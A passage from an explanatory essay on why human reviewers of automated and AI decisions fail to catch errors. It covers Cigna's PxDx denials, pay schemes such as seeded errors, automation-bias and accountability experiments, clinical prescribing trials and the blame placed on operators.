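The speed was part of the design. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the system, told ProPublica that reviewing each rejection by hand would be an "administrative hassle" and require many more doctors. Processing a denial normally could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the tests. Cigna also sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had handled.

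Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, so it was unlikely to learn that a denial was wrong. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed after Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that had confirmed he had a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna rejected his first appeal. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found that it had been medically necessary.

The speed of the 300,000 denials proves that doctors did not review them individually, but nobody has published the share that were wrong. Cigna told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them, and that the system existed to speed up payment for routine screenings. In court it called the report "misleading and inflammatory", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

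The courts have not settled the matter. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that in March 2025 a federal judge in California let part of a proposed class action proceed. The judge dismissed the claims that Cigna had wrongly denied benefits, but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them. Courthouse News reported that three plaintiffs lost their claims because, according to Cigna, the algorithm had never evaluated their cases. In August 2026 the two sides were still gathering evidence and agreed to seek more time (joint stipulation, *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, 2026).

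Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that doctors who rubber-stamped the software's output would find it difficult to comply with state law, which requires them to be objective and flexible in each case. Any such rule is limited because a signature shows only that a doctor was present. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, makes the same objection to new American rules on government use of AI, several of which require human review. Spatola wants agencies to test whether officials can realistically scrutinise a system's output in the time they have. The test would require an agency's caseload, its reviewers' hours and a timed sample of competent checks.

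## Paying reviewers to catch errors

A reviewer who has enough time to check may still have little reason to. An employer can supply a reason by paying for accuracy, which raises the reviewer's own loss from a missed error (L in the clerk's inequality). But the payment has to grow as the automation improves, which Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call the human-AI contracting paradox. According to a summary of their work by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, a rational employer might respond by delaying the adoption of a better AI, letting the AI work alone and accepting its occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable AI because it keeps reviewers engaged.

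### Why pay for accuracy becomes so expensive

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a general version of this result. In their model, an AI gets a task wrong with probability p. A reviewer who puts in effort e, at a burden of c(e), catches a wrong output with probability q(e). The final output is then correct with probability

1 − p + p × q(e)

Effort appears only in the last term, because it makes a difference only when the AI is wrong. If the employer pays R for each correct output, a little more effort adds R × p × q′(e) to the reviewer's expected pay, where q′(e) is the rate at which effort improves the chance of a catch. The reviewer stops when this equals c′(e), the rate at which effort becomes more burdensome. To get a given level of effort, the employer therefore has to pay

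R = c′(e) / (p × q′(e))

This doubles whenever p halves.

The clerk's case shows how rewarding correct payments becomes more expensive as errors become rarer. The clerk needs at least $1 to bother checking a payment, and a check finds 80% of errors. If 1% of payments are wrong, the clerk is right 99% of the time without checking and 99.8% of the time with it. A reward of $125 for each correct payment is just enough to make checking worthwhile, since 0.8% of $125 is $1. But the insurer has to pay that reward on nearly every payment, including the 99% that the software got right by itself. It spends almost $125 per payment for a check that saves it $40 on average. If the software improves until only 0.1% of payments are wrong, the reward rises to $1,250 and the average saving falls to $4.

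Fining the clerk $125 for each missed error would give the same incentive for far less money. But pay in the model cannot be negative, and few clerks would take a job in which a bad day could leave them owing their employer money.

Yin and colleagues prove that, if reviewers are indifferent to risk, every scheme in which pay rises in proportion to the number of correct outputs has this problem. Keeping effort above a fixed level requires an average payment of at least C/p, where C depends on that level. Colliard and Zhao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, describe a similar effect in investment. Better AI makes a project more likely to succeed even if the worker shirks, so preventing shirking becomes more expensive.

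Ordinary spot checks reduce what the insurer spends on auditing, but not what it spends on rewarding the clerk. Suppose the insurer audits a random 5% of payments and rewards the clerk only for the correct ones among those. The clerk then has a 1 in 20 chance of being rewarded for a correct payment, so the reward has to be 20 times as large, or $2,500. The average reward is still about $125 per payment.

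Many online labelling companies test workers with "gold questions", tasks to which they already know the answer. These fail if the AI helps with them as usual, because the AI gets 99% of them right and a worker who copies it will score the same. Comparing several workers' answers has the same weakness, since workers who all copy the AI will agree with one another.

More complicated schemes can be cheaper. Yin and colleagues also consider any scheme in which pay depends only on which outputs are correct and never falls when more of them are. For these, they prove a weaker bound, in which the average payment must be at least

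μ⁻¹(C × log(1/p))

Here μ gives the value a reviewer places on a sum of money, and μ⁻¹ converts that value back into money. This bound also grows without limit as p falls, but slowly. For a reviewer who is indifferent to risk, cutting p from 1% to 0.1% multiplies C/p by ten but raises the logarithmic bound by only 50%.

More complicated schemes can do better, such as paying for whole batches. Suppose the clerk earns a prize only if all 100 payments in a batch are correct. If 1% of payments are wrong, the chance of a perfect batch is 37% without checking and 82% with it. A prize of about $221 is enough to make the clerk check everything, and it costs the insurer an average of $1.81 per payment instead of $125. If only 0.1% of payments are wrong, most batches are perfect anyway, and the average cost rises to $13 per payment. Using batches of 1,000 would bring it back down to $1.82, but the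 insurer would have to pay someone else to check whether all 1,000 payments were correct.

The insurer could also pay only for confirmed corrections. With 1% of payments wrong, a clerk who checks everything corrects 0.8% of them, so a reward of $125 for each correction averages $1 per payment. With 0.1% wrong, the reward has to be $1,250 to average the same $1. Neither theorem covers this scheme, because the reward depends on whether the software was wrong as well as on whether the final payment was right. The drawback is that rewards are rare. At the lower error rate, a clerk who checks 100 payments a day would earn one about every two and a half weeks, and might do everything right for months without earning any.

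### Paying for seeded errors

Yin and colleagues propose making these rewards more frequent by planting errors. The employer forces the AI to give a wrong output on a random share ρ of tasks. The employer already has the right answers to these tasks, and pays the reviewer a bonus b for each one corrected. Because the reviewer cannot tell which tasks contain planted errors, they have to treat all tasks alike.

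A reviewer who puts in effort e corrects a seeded error with probability q(e), so the expected benefit from each task is

ρ × μ(b) × q(e) − c(e)

This is greatest when

ρ × μ(b) × q′(e) = c′(e)

The AI's error rate p does not appear in the equation. The employer chooses both ρ and b, so it can hold reviewers' effort steady no matter how good the AI becomes.

In the paper's simplest case, q(e) = e, c(e) = e²/2 and the reviewer is indifferent to risk, which gives e = ρ × b. Suppose the insurer wants the clerk to catch 80% of errors. That takes an effort of 0.8, which is a burden on the clerk equivalent to 32 cents per payment. If 5% of payments contain a seeded error, the bonus has to be $16, because 0.05 × 16 = 0.8. The clerk corrects 80% of the seeded errors, so the insurer pays an average of 64 cents per payment in bonuses. The table compares this with a reward for every correct payment,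 set to produce the same effort.

| Payments the software gets wrong | Average pay per payment, reward for each correct one | Average pay per payment, seeded errors |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $15.84 | $0.64 |
| 1% | $79.84 | $0.64 |
| 0.1% | $799.84 | $0.64 |

The insurer could also seed 1% of payments and offer $80, or 20% and offer $4, for the same average bonus. Seeding more errors takes more of the clerk's time and more work to prepare, but seeding fewer makes the prizes large and rare again, and such prizes are worth less to people who dislike risk.

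Seeding may improve checking even without a bonus, as it did for the students in the experiment by Becker and colleagues.

Yin and colleagues tested their scheme only on simulated workers, assuming that workers choose their effort by the formula above. The scheme produced equally precise estimates for about 80% less money on data from an election survey and about 70% less on data from protein research. These simulations show what the scheme could save if people behaved as the model assumes, but they don't test whether people do.

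### How reviewers respond to a better AI

The best-known experiment on the problem, Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), predates today's AI systems. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to decide which applicants for a software job should get an interview, judging only their mathematical ability. The applications came from real people who had taken an international maths test, so each decision was objectively right or wrong. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate, $40.25 on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

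Each recruiter worked with no AI, an AI that was right 75% of the time, one that was right 85% of the time, or a nearly perfect one. Those with an AI were told how accurate it was and practised with it first. The table shows the results for 32 applications each, adjusted for differences between recruiters.

| AI's accuracy | Seconds per application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20.2 | 72.3% |
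| 75% | 30.2 | 75.4% |
| 85% | 18.8 | 74.4% |
| Over 99% | 18.8 | 84.8% |

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about eleven seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% AI. This fits the models, in which checking pays more when the AI is wrong more often. But everyone was offered the same bonus, so the experiment cannot show the effect of a larger one. Recruiters with the 85% AI also spent about as long as those with no AI, so the difference is better described as the worse AI making recruiters work harder than as the better AI making them work less.

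The experiment is weak evidence that a worse AI can lead to better decisions, though it is often cited for this. The gap in correct decisions was one percentage point and could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The worse AI's advantage was clearer on a ten-point score that also counted recruiters' confidence, but even that was borderline (p = 0.06).

Recruiters with the 85% accurate AI also overruled it too often. They were right only 74% of the time, but would have been right about 85% of the time if they had always copied it. They followed about 74% of its recommendations, and many of the ones they rejected must have been correct. Even recruiters with the nearly perfect AI rejected about 15% of its advice. A larger bonus for finding the AI's mistakes might have made these recruiters less accurate by encouraging them to overrule it more.

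Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found a similar mixture of reduced effort and excessive confidence in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. Online participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, with help from an AI that gave the probability that each statement was true. Everyone earned 35 cents for each correct answer and could win another $20 in a lottery that favoured accurate people. The researchers did not vary these payments, so their study also measures how effort changes with the AI rather than with pay.

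In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI's probability that it was true was 100% than when it was 50%. In the second stage, with 2,000 other people, some statements came with the AI's probability and some without. Showing the probability cut the average time from about 48 seconds to 45, and the share of statements for which people reported using outside sources from 69% to 63%. Accuracy still rose from 68.9% to 72.3%, because the AI's information improved accuracy more than the reduced effort lowered it.

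It makes sense to check less when the AI is confident, because there are fewer errors to find. But in those cases, participants did worse than the AI would have done alone. Agarwal and colleagues traced this mainly to participants overrating their own information rather than underrating the AI's. Accuracy was highest, at 74.9%, when the AI decided the cases it was confident about and people decided the rest.

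Dividing the work this way also makes accuracy pay much cheaper. If the clerk sees only payments that have a 40% chance of being wrong, a reward of $3.13 for each correct payment makes checking worthwhile, compared with $125 when the chance is 1%. The Wharton summary similarly recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. The division works only if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, because nobody reviews the mistakes it makes with high confidence.

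### Changing what people are paid for

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, did vary the pay. They start from a reviewer who can either accept the AI's answer or work out their own. If wrong answers carry no penalty, the reviewer gains from accepting when

P(AI) ≥ P(H) − λ/γ

Here P(AI) and P(H) are the chances that the AI and the human are right, γ is the reward for a correct answer, and λ is the burden of working out the answer. With a reward of 6 pence and a burden worth 1 penny, the human does better to accept the AI's answer even if it is up to 17 percentage points less likely to be right than their own.

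The researchers therefore added a bonus θ for correct answers that people work out themselves. The condition for accepting the AI's answer becomes

P(AI) ≥ P(H) + (θ × P(H) − λ)/γ

The bias disappears when the bonus θ equals λ/P(H). Someone who would be right half the time and values the effort of the work at 1 penny needs a bonus of 2 pence. A larger bonus creates the opposite bias. If the reward and the bonus are both 3 pence, the same person is better off rejecting the AI's answer unless the AI is at least 17 percentage points more accurate than they are.

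In the experiment, 180 people had five minutes to identify the objects in up to 30 distorted images. They saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepted the answer or picked one themselves from 16 options. The researchers tested three kinds of pay, each with a maximum of £1.80.

| | 6p for each correct answer | 3p, plus 3p if they chose it themselves | 3p, plus 6p if they chose it themselves and the AI was unsure |
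|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy overall | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Accuracy where the AI usually beats people | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

A few pence greatly changed people's behaviour but hardly affected how often they were right. Holstein and colleagues report the differences in overall accuracy as highly significant, but by their own measure these were only about a tenth of a standard deviation. With 60 people in each group, a difference that small would normally be indistinguishable from chance. The gain on images where people usually beat the AI is larger and more plausible, but also uncertain.

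The targeted bonus also slowed people down. Multiplying accuracy by the number of images completed gives roughly 15 correct answers per person with that bonus and 16 with no bonus. An employer with a fixed number of reviewers and a long queue might therefore prefer to pay no bonus.

One reason the flat 3-pence bonus did so little is that people could earn it without thinking. They could decline the AI's answer, then choose the same answer from the list. One participant said of cases where the AI agreed, "then I would go ahead and take the additional bonus payment." People chose the AI's answer this way 45% of the time with the flat bonus, 32% with the targeted one and 17% with none. Some of them had probably looked at the image and agreed with the AI, so these figures overstate the cheating. But people with the flat bonus also got through the most images, which is hard to explain if they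 were doing more of the work themselves.

*Raising the Stakes* tested a penalty instead. Online workers judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, saw an AI's opinion, and could then change their answers. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong about half of them. In the first experiment, 40 of the 85 participants with usable data received a fixed payment. The other 45 could earn a bonus on each half of the reviews. One bonus started at $2 and fell by 80 cents for each mistake, and the other started at $1 and fell by 10 cents.

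When people first answered wrongly and the AI was right, those with 80 cents at stake were more likely to switch to its answer than those on fixed pay. They were no better at resisting the AI when it was wrong, and people with 10 cents at stake were worse. These effects were tiny, and overall accuracy was 49% with the penalties and 48% without.

People were evidently guessing. In the clerk's inequality, d was close to zero, so raising L could have little effect. The penalty may also have stopped motivating people early, because three mistakes used up the whole $2, and someone who guesses makes about four mistakes in eight reviews.

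Pay worked better in the experiment by Busse and colleagues, where people only had to read who had signed a message. Holstein and colleagues also cite earlier research on online workers, which found that performance pay improved quality only on tasks where extra effort helped. An employer should therefore find out whether a careful reviewer can spot the errors before paying anyone to look for them.

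### How a bonus for catching errors can backfire

Yin and colleagues assume that reviewers never overrule a correct output. This assumption is unsafe, because Dell'Acqua's recruiters often overruled good advice, and a bonus paid only for catching errors gives reviewers no reason to avoid doing so. In a labelling task, the reviewer at least has to supply the right answer to earn the bonus, but a clerk who only approves or rejects payments could reject all of them unread and collect the bonus for every seeded error.

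The insurer could prevent this by charging the clerk for each correct payment rejected. With errors seeded in 5% of payments and a $16 bonus for catching one, rejecting a payment unread earns the clerk 80 cents on average. About 95% of payments are correct, so the charge would have to be at least 84 cents to cancel that gain. A much higher charge would make the clerk reluctant to reject doubtful payments. The insurer would also have to investigate rejected payments to find out which were correct.

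Seeded errors also fail, though less visibly, if reviewers learn to recognise them. Errors an employer makes up may be cruder than the AI's own mistakes, or may repeat a pattern. Yin and colleagues suggest that employers who cannot control the AI's output use tasks it actually gets wrong, but warn that this can make the mix of tasks unrepresentative.

Suppose the clerk learns to recognise 80% of the seeded errors at a glance. Only about 1% of the remaining payments contain a seeded error, so fully checking one now earns an average bonus of about 17 cents instead of 80. By the formula, the clerk's effort falls from 0.8 to 0.17, and the catch rate for real errors falls from 80% to 17%. The clerk still corrects all the seeded errors recognised at a glance and 17% of the others, for a total of 83%. Because the insurer measures only seeded errors, it sees the catch rate rise from 80% to 83%.

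The theory also assumes that reviewers know ρ, b and their own chance of catching an error, and choose their effort accordingly. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that real reviewers differ and that an employer may not know how effort affects their accuracy. A bonus that suits a quick, experienced clerk may be too small to motivate a slower one.

Some of what people do in these experiments is hard to explain by incentives. In an interview for *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (Krass, 2025), Moehring said that fact-checkers sometimes overruled the AI even when it gave a 95% chance that a statement was true. Following the AI would have been easier and would usually have paid better. Moehring called this a puzzle and attributed it mainly to overconfidence. Overconfident reviewers may also overestimate how many seeded errors they will find, and so could work harder than the formula predicts,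 at least until they receive their first bonus.

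## Holding reviewers accountable

An employer can also make a missed error worse for a reviewer, without spending money, by holding the reviewer accountable for it. Reviewers are accountable when they expect to have to justify their conduct to someone who can reward or penalise it. A clerk may dread explaining a wrong payment to a supervisor as much as paying a fine. But accountability gives the clerk a reason to satisfy the supervisor, which does not always require checking payments.

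### Which kinds of accountability improve thinking

In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed research on how people make decisions they expect to have to justify. They concluded that people think hardest and most self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to an audience whose views they do not know. It also helps if the audience wants accuracy, is reasonably well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares more about how people reached the decision than about its result.

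Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, tested why the timing and the audience matter. People who had not yet committed themselves and knew their audience's view moved towards it. Those who did not know the audience's view had to prepare for objections from any direction, so they considered more sides of the question. Those who had already committed themselves spent most of their effort defending what they had said.

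A clerk whose supervisor obviously wants the queue cleared can please the supervisor by approving payments. If the supervisor asks about a payment only after it has gone out, the clerk will look for ways to justify approving it. *Do the Right Thing* describes a similar problem among advertising professionals in a simulated meeting. Accountability sometimes led them to stress the information that the people they answered to would find acceptable, rather than the most accurate.

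Judging clerks by results has the same weakness as paying them for correct payments, because when errors are rare, a clerk who approves everything unread does almost as well as a careful one. Asking how each clerk checked a payment would distinguish the two. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency* cites an experiment by Pitesa and Thau in which people made simulated investments for someone else. Those who expected to explain their reasoning took fewer risks that favoured themselves than those who expected to explain the result.

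Accountability cannot make up for missing knowledge. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) applies d′ and c, the measures used for rare targets, to intelligence analysts. Unless accountability changes what information analysts use or how they use it, d′ stays the same and only the mix of misses and false alarms changes. *Misplaced Intuitions in Interventions to Reduce Attractiveness-Based Discrimination* similarly notes that accountability has reduced bias only when people knew beforehand that they would be held accountable and the bias came from neglecting relevant information.

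### Accountability for watching automation

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights. They kept a symbol on a moving target, watched four gauges and reported when they passed points on a map. Half had an automated aid that alerted them when something needed a response. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map never were.

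The aid failed to report 6 of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other occasions, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions. They thought the aid's instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so they did not follow them because they overrated the aid.

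In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether accountability reduces omission and commission errors. People made fewer of these errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Holding people accountable for their response times or their tracking of the target did not have the same effect.

The clerk's inequality explains this difference. Holding reviewers accountable for accuracy raises L, their loss from a missed error, while holding them accountable for speed raises c, the burden of a check. Cigna held its reviewers accountable for speed with a monthly scorecard of cases handled.

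Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* (1998) that imposing accountability on professional pilots made no significant difference to their performance in simulated flights. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and their use of the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, also analysed their results by whether people felt accountable.

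Both results can be right. Pilots already answer to an airline, a regulator and their passengers, so explaining themselves to a researcher adds little. Students in a simulator have almost nothing at stake until someone asks them to account for their decisions. If this explains the difference, accountability should help most where reviewers currently face no consequences.

The result for pilots who felt accountable is harder to apply in practice, because the researchers could not assign that feeling at random. Conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more, and some pilots may have reported feeling accountable because they knew they had just checked carefully. An airline that made its pilots feel accountable might therefore not get the same benefit.

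### Justifications and comparisons with colleagues

Doctors often prescribe antibiotics for colds, flu and acute bronchitis, although antibiotics rarely help. In *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing*, Meeker and colleagues (2016) tested three ways to discourage this. They randomly assigned 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles, with 248 clinicians, to receive none, one or more of them for 18 months. All the clinicians also received education about prescribing guidelines.

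The first intervention, suggested alternatives, used the ordering software to offer treatments other than antibiotics. The second asked clinicians to type a justification for the prescription, and their justification then appeared in the patient's record. If they left it blank, a note that they had given no justification appeared instead. The third was a monthly email comparing each clinician's rate of inappropriate prescribing with the rates of the best performers.

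CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* reports that the researchers followed the clinicians for another year after the interventions ended. The table shows the share of visits at which clinicians prescribed an unnecessary antibiotic. The follow-up has its own starting column because it estimated the rates at the end of the trial slightly differently.

| Group | Start of trial | End of trial | End of trial, follow-up estimate | One year later |
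|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 24.1% | 13.1% | 14.2% | 11.8% |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 7.4% | 8.8% |
| Written justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 6.1% | 10.2% |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | 4.8% | 6.3% |

Written justification reduced prescribing by 7.0 percentage points more than no intervention, and peer comparison by 5.2 points more. Suggested alternatives had a similar estimated effect, 5.0 points, but the trend was not reliably different from the control group's. Prescribing also fell sharply in the control group, perhaps partly because the clinicians had volunteered for a study of their prescribing.

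Written justification may have worked because clinicians did not want colleagues to read a poor excuse, or because typing one was a nuisance. The trial cannot separate these explanations. Peer comparison is better evidence that reputation matters, because the email did not interrupt a prescription, make one harder to write or draw attention to a particular patient. But peer comparison fits the definition of accountability only loosely, since nobody had to justify anything.

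The effect of written justification largely disappeared once the software stopped prompting for it. At the end of the trial, clinicians in that group prescribed unnecessary antibiotics 8.1 percentage points less often than the control group, and a year later the gap was 1.6 points. The peer comparison group's gap shrank from 9.4 points to 5.5, and it was the only group that still did significantly better than the controls. According to CIDRAP, the researchers suggested that clinicians may have been less likely to notice that the emails had stopped than that the prompt was missing, or may have come to see careful prescribing as part of who they were.

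The effect of peer comparison can also fade. *Antibiotic Prescribing Patterns for Respiratory Tract Illnesses* covers 260,900 visits to 29 practices that combined peer comparison with an educational session. Clinicians prescribed antibiotics at 35.2% of visits before the programme, 23.0% during it and 28.9% in the 14 months after the feedback stopped. Almost half of the improvement disappeared, but the study had no control group, so other changes could account for some of the rise or fall.

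Small trials can exaggerate the benefit too. In *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, a pilot of the same three interventions, unnecessary prescribing fell by 30 percentage points with peer comparison and by 9 with no intervention. But the peer comparison group had three clinicians and started at 41.9%, far above the others, so its rate would probably have fallen anyway. Written justification did no better than no intervention.

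In *Reducing Care Overuse in Older Patients Using Professional Norms and Accountability*, Persell and colleagues (2024) combined several of these ideas in one set of alerts. The trial covered 371 clinicians at 60 practices for 18 months. All the practices received brief education, and half also received alerts that stressed the possible harms of unnecessary care, described what other clinicians did and held clinicians accountable for going ahead with it.

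| Unnecessary care | Yearly rate per 100 patients before | Extra reduction with the alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer blood tests in men aged 76 and over | 24.9 | 8.7 |
| Urine tests without a specific reason in women aged 65 and over | 23.9 | 5.5 |
| Overtreatment of diabetes in patients aged 75 and over | 16.8 | 1.4 |

The alerts worked well for tests that clinicians could simply not order. They did much less for diabetes, where clinicians had to change a treatment that patients were already taking. Poorly controlled diabetes also became slightly more common among previously overtreated patients, by about one patient in 200. Because the alerts combined three messages, the trial cannot show how much accountability contributed.

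These trials support accountability more strongly than the cockpit experiments do, but the clinicians' task was easier than most reviewing. They usually knew that an antibiotic would not cure a cold, so they had no hidden error to find. Accountability helped them act on what they knew, but it may do less for a reviewer who has to find a wrong figure in a long document.

### Accountability for checking AI output

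Wilkins notes in a thesis that little research covers accountability in work with automation. Le and Kunz (2026), in *When Humans Stop Thinking*, address this with six experiments involving 1,370 people. Participants played an office worker and checked AI-written text against information that exposed any errors. In the first experiment, they reviewed four social media posts for a clothing shop. One post wrongly said that the shop was open all day, every day. Another offered free shipping on all orders, although the shop offered it only on orders over $50.

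The researchers told the high-accountability group to verify everything thoroughly, submit their work to a manager and justify their decisions. They told the low-accountability group that only basic verification was necessary and that no manager would review the work. These instructions changed the task as well as the accountability, so anyone in the low-accountability group who checked less may just have been following instructions.

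Only half of the experiments measured what people did with the AI's output:

| Experiment | Material to review | Main outcome | What else varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Social media posts | Accepting or rejecting each post | – |
| 1B | Summary of customer feedback | Accepting or rejecting it | – |
| 2 | Promotional email | Accepting or rejecting it | – |
| 3 | Refund request | Stated willingness to oversee AI output | Complexity and workload |
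| 4 | Clinic appointments | Stated willingness to oversee AI output | Shared or independent work |
| 5 | Warranty decision | Stated tendency to accept wrong output | Judged on procedure or results |

In every experiment, people who felt less accountable scored higher on complacency, the researchers' term for intentionally neglecting to check. Each one-point drop in felt accountability, on a seven-point scale, was associated with a rise of 0.14 to 0.32 points in complacency. In the experiments that recorded decisions, each extra point of complacency raised the odds of accepting an error by 40% to 75%.

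Multiplying the two links gives a much smaller figure. A one-point drop in felt accountability raised the odds of accepting an error by about 11% to 17% through complacency. In the first experiment, average felt accountability differed by only 0.44 points between the two groups. If half of the high-accountability group accepted an error, that difference would lead about 52% of the low-accountability group to accept one. In the promotional email experiment, where the groups differed by 2.76 points, about 57% would. Apart from this effect through complacency, felt accountability had no significant link with accepting an error in any of the tests.

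Even these estimates assume that feeling accountable makes people less complacent. The regressions appear to use people's ratings of how accountable they felt rather than the group the researchers put them in. Careful people may feel more accountable whatever their instructions, so the result may have the same weakness as the finding about pilots. Le and Kunz call a lack of accountability "the primary driver" of complacency, a stronger claim than this evidence supports. A more direct test would compare the share of errors that each randomly assigned group accepted.

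The third experiment suggests that accountability matters most under pressure. When the task was complex and the workload heavy, each one-point drop in how accountable people felt went with a 0.37-point rise in complacency. In the other three combinations of complexity and workload, the rise was between zero and 0.14 points and could have been due to chance. However, participants only imagined the workload from a description.

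In the fourth experiment, complacent people were less willing to oversee the AI if their work was part of a team's, but not if they worked alone. This may be because they expected colleagues to catch mistakes. But the researchers also told people in teams that errors could disrupt the clinic, and told those working alone that errors would have minimal impact.

In the last experiment, more complacent people were more likely to accept the AI's wrong warranty decision when they expected to be judged on following company procedure, but not when they expected to be judged on the result. This seems to contradict Lerner and Tetlock, but they mean something different by "process". Their audience wants to hear how someone reasoned, while the manager in the experiment wanted to know whether employees had followed the steps. An employee can follow every step without thinking about the answer. Judging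 people on results also did not clearly make them less likely to accept errors overall.

### Empty reasons and defensive refusals

Tetlock and Mellers warn that accountability for process can "ossify into bureaucratic rituals". A justification box is especially prone to this, because software that requires text cannot easily make people think. A doctor can type a full stop, paste the last patient's reason or write "will monitor", which was already one of the most common reasons for overriding drug alerts. If nobody reads the reasons, the box only adds a little typing. Written justification reduced antibiotic prescribing when colleagues could read the reasons in the patient's record.

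Better documentation can also be mistaken for better decisions. Persell and colleagues counted urine tests that lacked a specific documented reason. Clinicians could lower that count by ordering fewer tests or by recording their reasons more often, and the researchers acknowledged that they could not fully distinguish the two using medical records.

Outcome targets encourage a different kind of evasion. Tetlock and Mellers describe managers at the food company Heinz who received bonuses only if earnings rose from the previous year. The managers changed the timing of shipments and paid early for services to produce steady growth, at a cost to the company. Reviewers judged on their error rate could similarly choose easy cases or argue that a missed error was not an error.

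Reviewers can also protect themselves by refusing too much. Gersen and Stephenson (2014), in *Over-Accountability*, analyse this kind of problem in political institutions. Even a rational supervisor who lacks information may reward bad actions, and accountability then makes people less likely to act in the supervisor's interests.

The clerk's case shows how this could happen. Suppose being blamed for a wrong payment is as bad for the clerk as losing $200, and 1% of payments are wrong. The clerk then loses an average of $2 by approving a payment unread. Checking it takes $1 of effort and misses a fifth of the errors, which adds an average loss of $0.40. The total is $1.40, so the clerk would check if those were the only options.

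But the clerk can also hold the payment for someone else to investigate. If a needless delay brings only a mild complaint, which the clerk minds as much as losing 10 cents, then holding every payment unread loses the clerk about 10 cents per payment on average. If each needless delay costs the insurer $100, holding everything costs it an average of $99 per payment, compared with $50 for approving everything unread. More blame for missed errors would not make the clerk check, because holding payments avoids that blame entirely. The insurer has to find out which held payments were correct and make the clerk answer for delaying them too.

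### Two people checking the same work

Organisations often add a second reviewer in the hope that one will catch what the other misses, but each then has less reason to check because the other might do it. Together they may therefore catch fewer than the 96% of errors expected from two reviewers who each independently catch 80%.

Suppose the insurer sends every payment to two clerks and blames both fully for a missed error, at $200 each. A check is worth $1.60 to a clerk whose colleague never checks, but only 32 cents to one whose colleague always does. Since a check takes $1 of effort, checking is worthwhile for one of them but not both. If neither knows what the other is doing, the stable outcome is that each checks about 47% of payments. Together they catch 61% of errors, compared with 80% for one clerk working alone. If they split the blame, at $100 each, neither has enough reason to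 check.

If blame cost each clerk more than $625, both would check everything and together catch 96% of errors. The model leaves out pride and trust between colleagues, and it assumes the clerks cannot agree to divide the work. But it shows that adding a reviewer can make checking worse even if both clerks are capable and attentive.

Second checks in hospitals are often not independent either. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook and colleagues (2021) watched nurses give drugs to children. Where hospital rules required a second nurse to check, one almost always did. But in more than 90% of cases, the first nurse had told the second what to expect, for instance by sharing the result of a dose calculation. These checks did not measurably reduce errors compared with one nurse checking alone, though the comparison is weak because very few of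 the doses that required a second check went without one.

In *Automation Bias and Errors*, Skitka and colleagues (2000) found that two-person crews in simulated cockpits were as likely as individuals to miss events the automation had not reported and to follow its wrong instructions. Sharing responsibility may explain this, but two people looking at the same display may also make the same mistake.

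An AI can seem like another checker. *Psychological pathways to responsible generative AI decision-making among teachers* argues that teachers may feel less accountable when they can say that a suggestion came from the model or that the policy named no one to check it. Assigning each check to a named person would remove the second excuse. Two named people could also look for different things, so neither can rely on the other's work.

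### Blaming the nearest person

Naming one person also makes it easier to blame that person for failures they could not prevent. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares such people to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. When an automated system fails, the nearest human operator takes the blame, even if they had little control over the system, and this protects the reputation of the system and its makers.

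One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light in the control room suggested that it had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. The operators misread the situation and reduced the flow of emergency cooling water. They received much of the blame, although the display had not shown them that the valve was still open.

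Operators may also feel less responsible for a system even as others hold them more responsible. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, Cummings warns that computer aids can weaken users' sense of moral responsibility for their decisions. Making users formally accountable works only if they can see the evidence, have time to examine it and have the authority to stop the system. The Cigna doctor who denied 121,000 claims in two months could not have reviewed them all, even under threat of a severe penalty.

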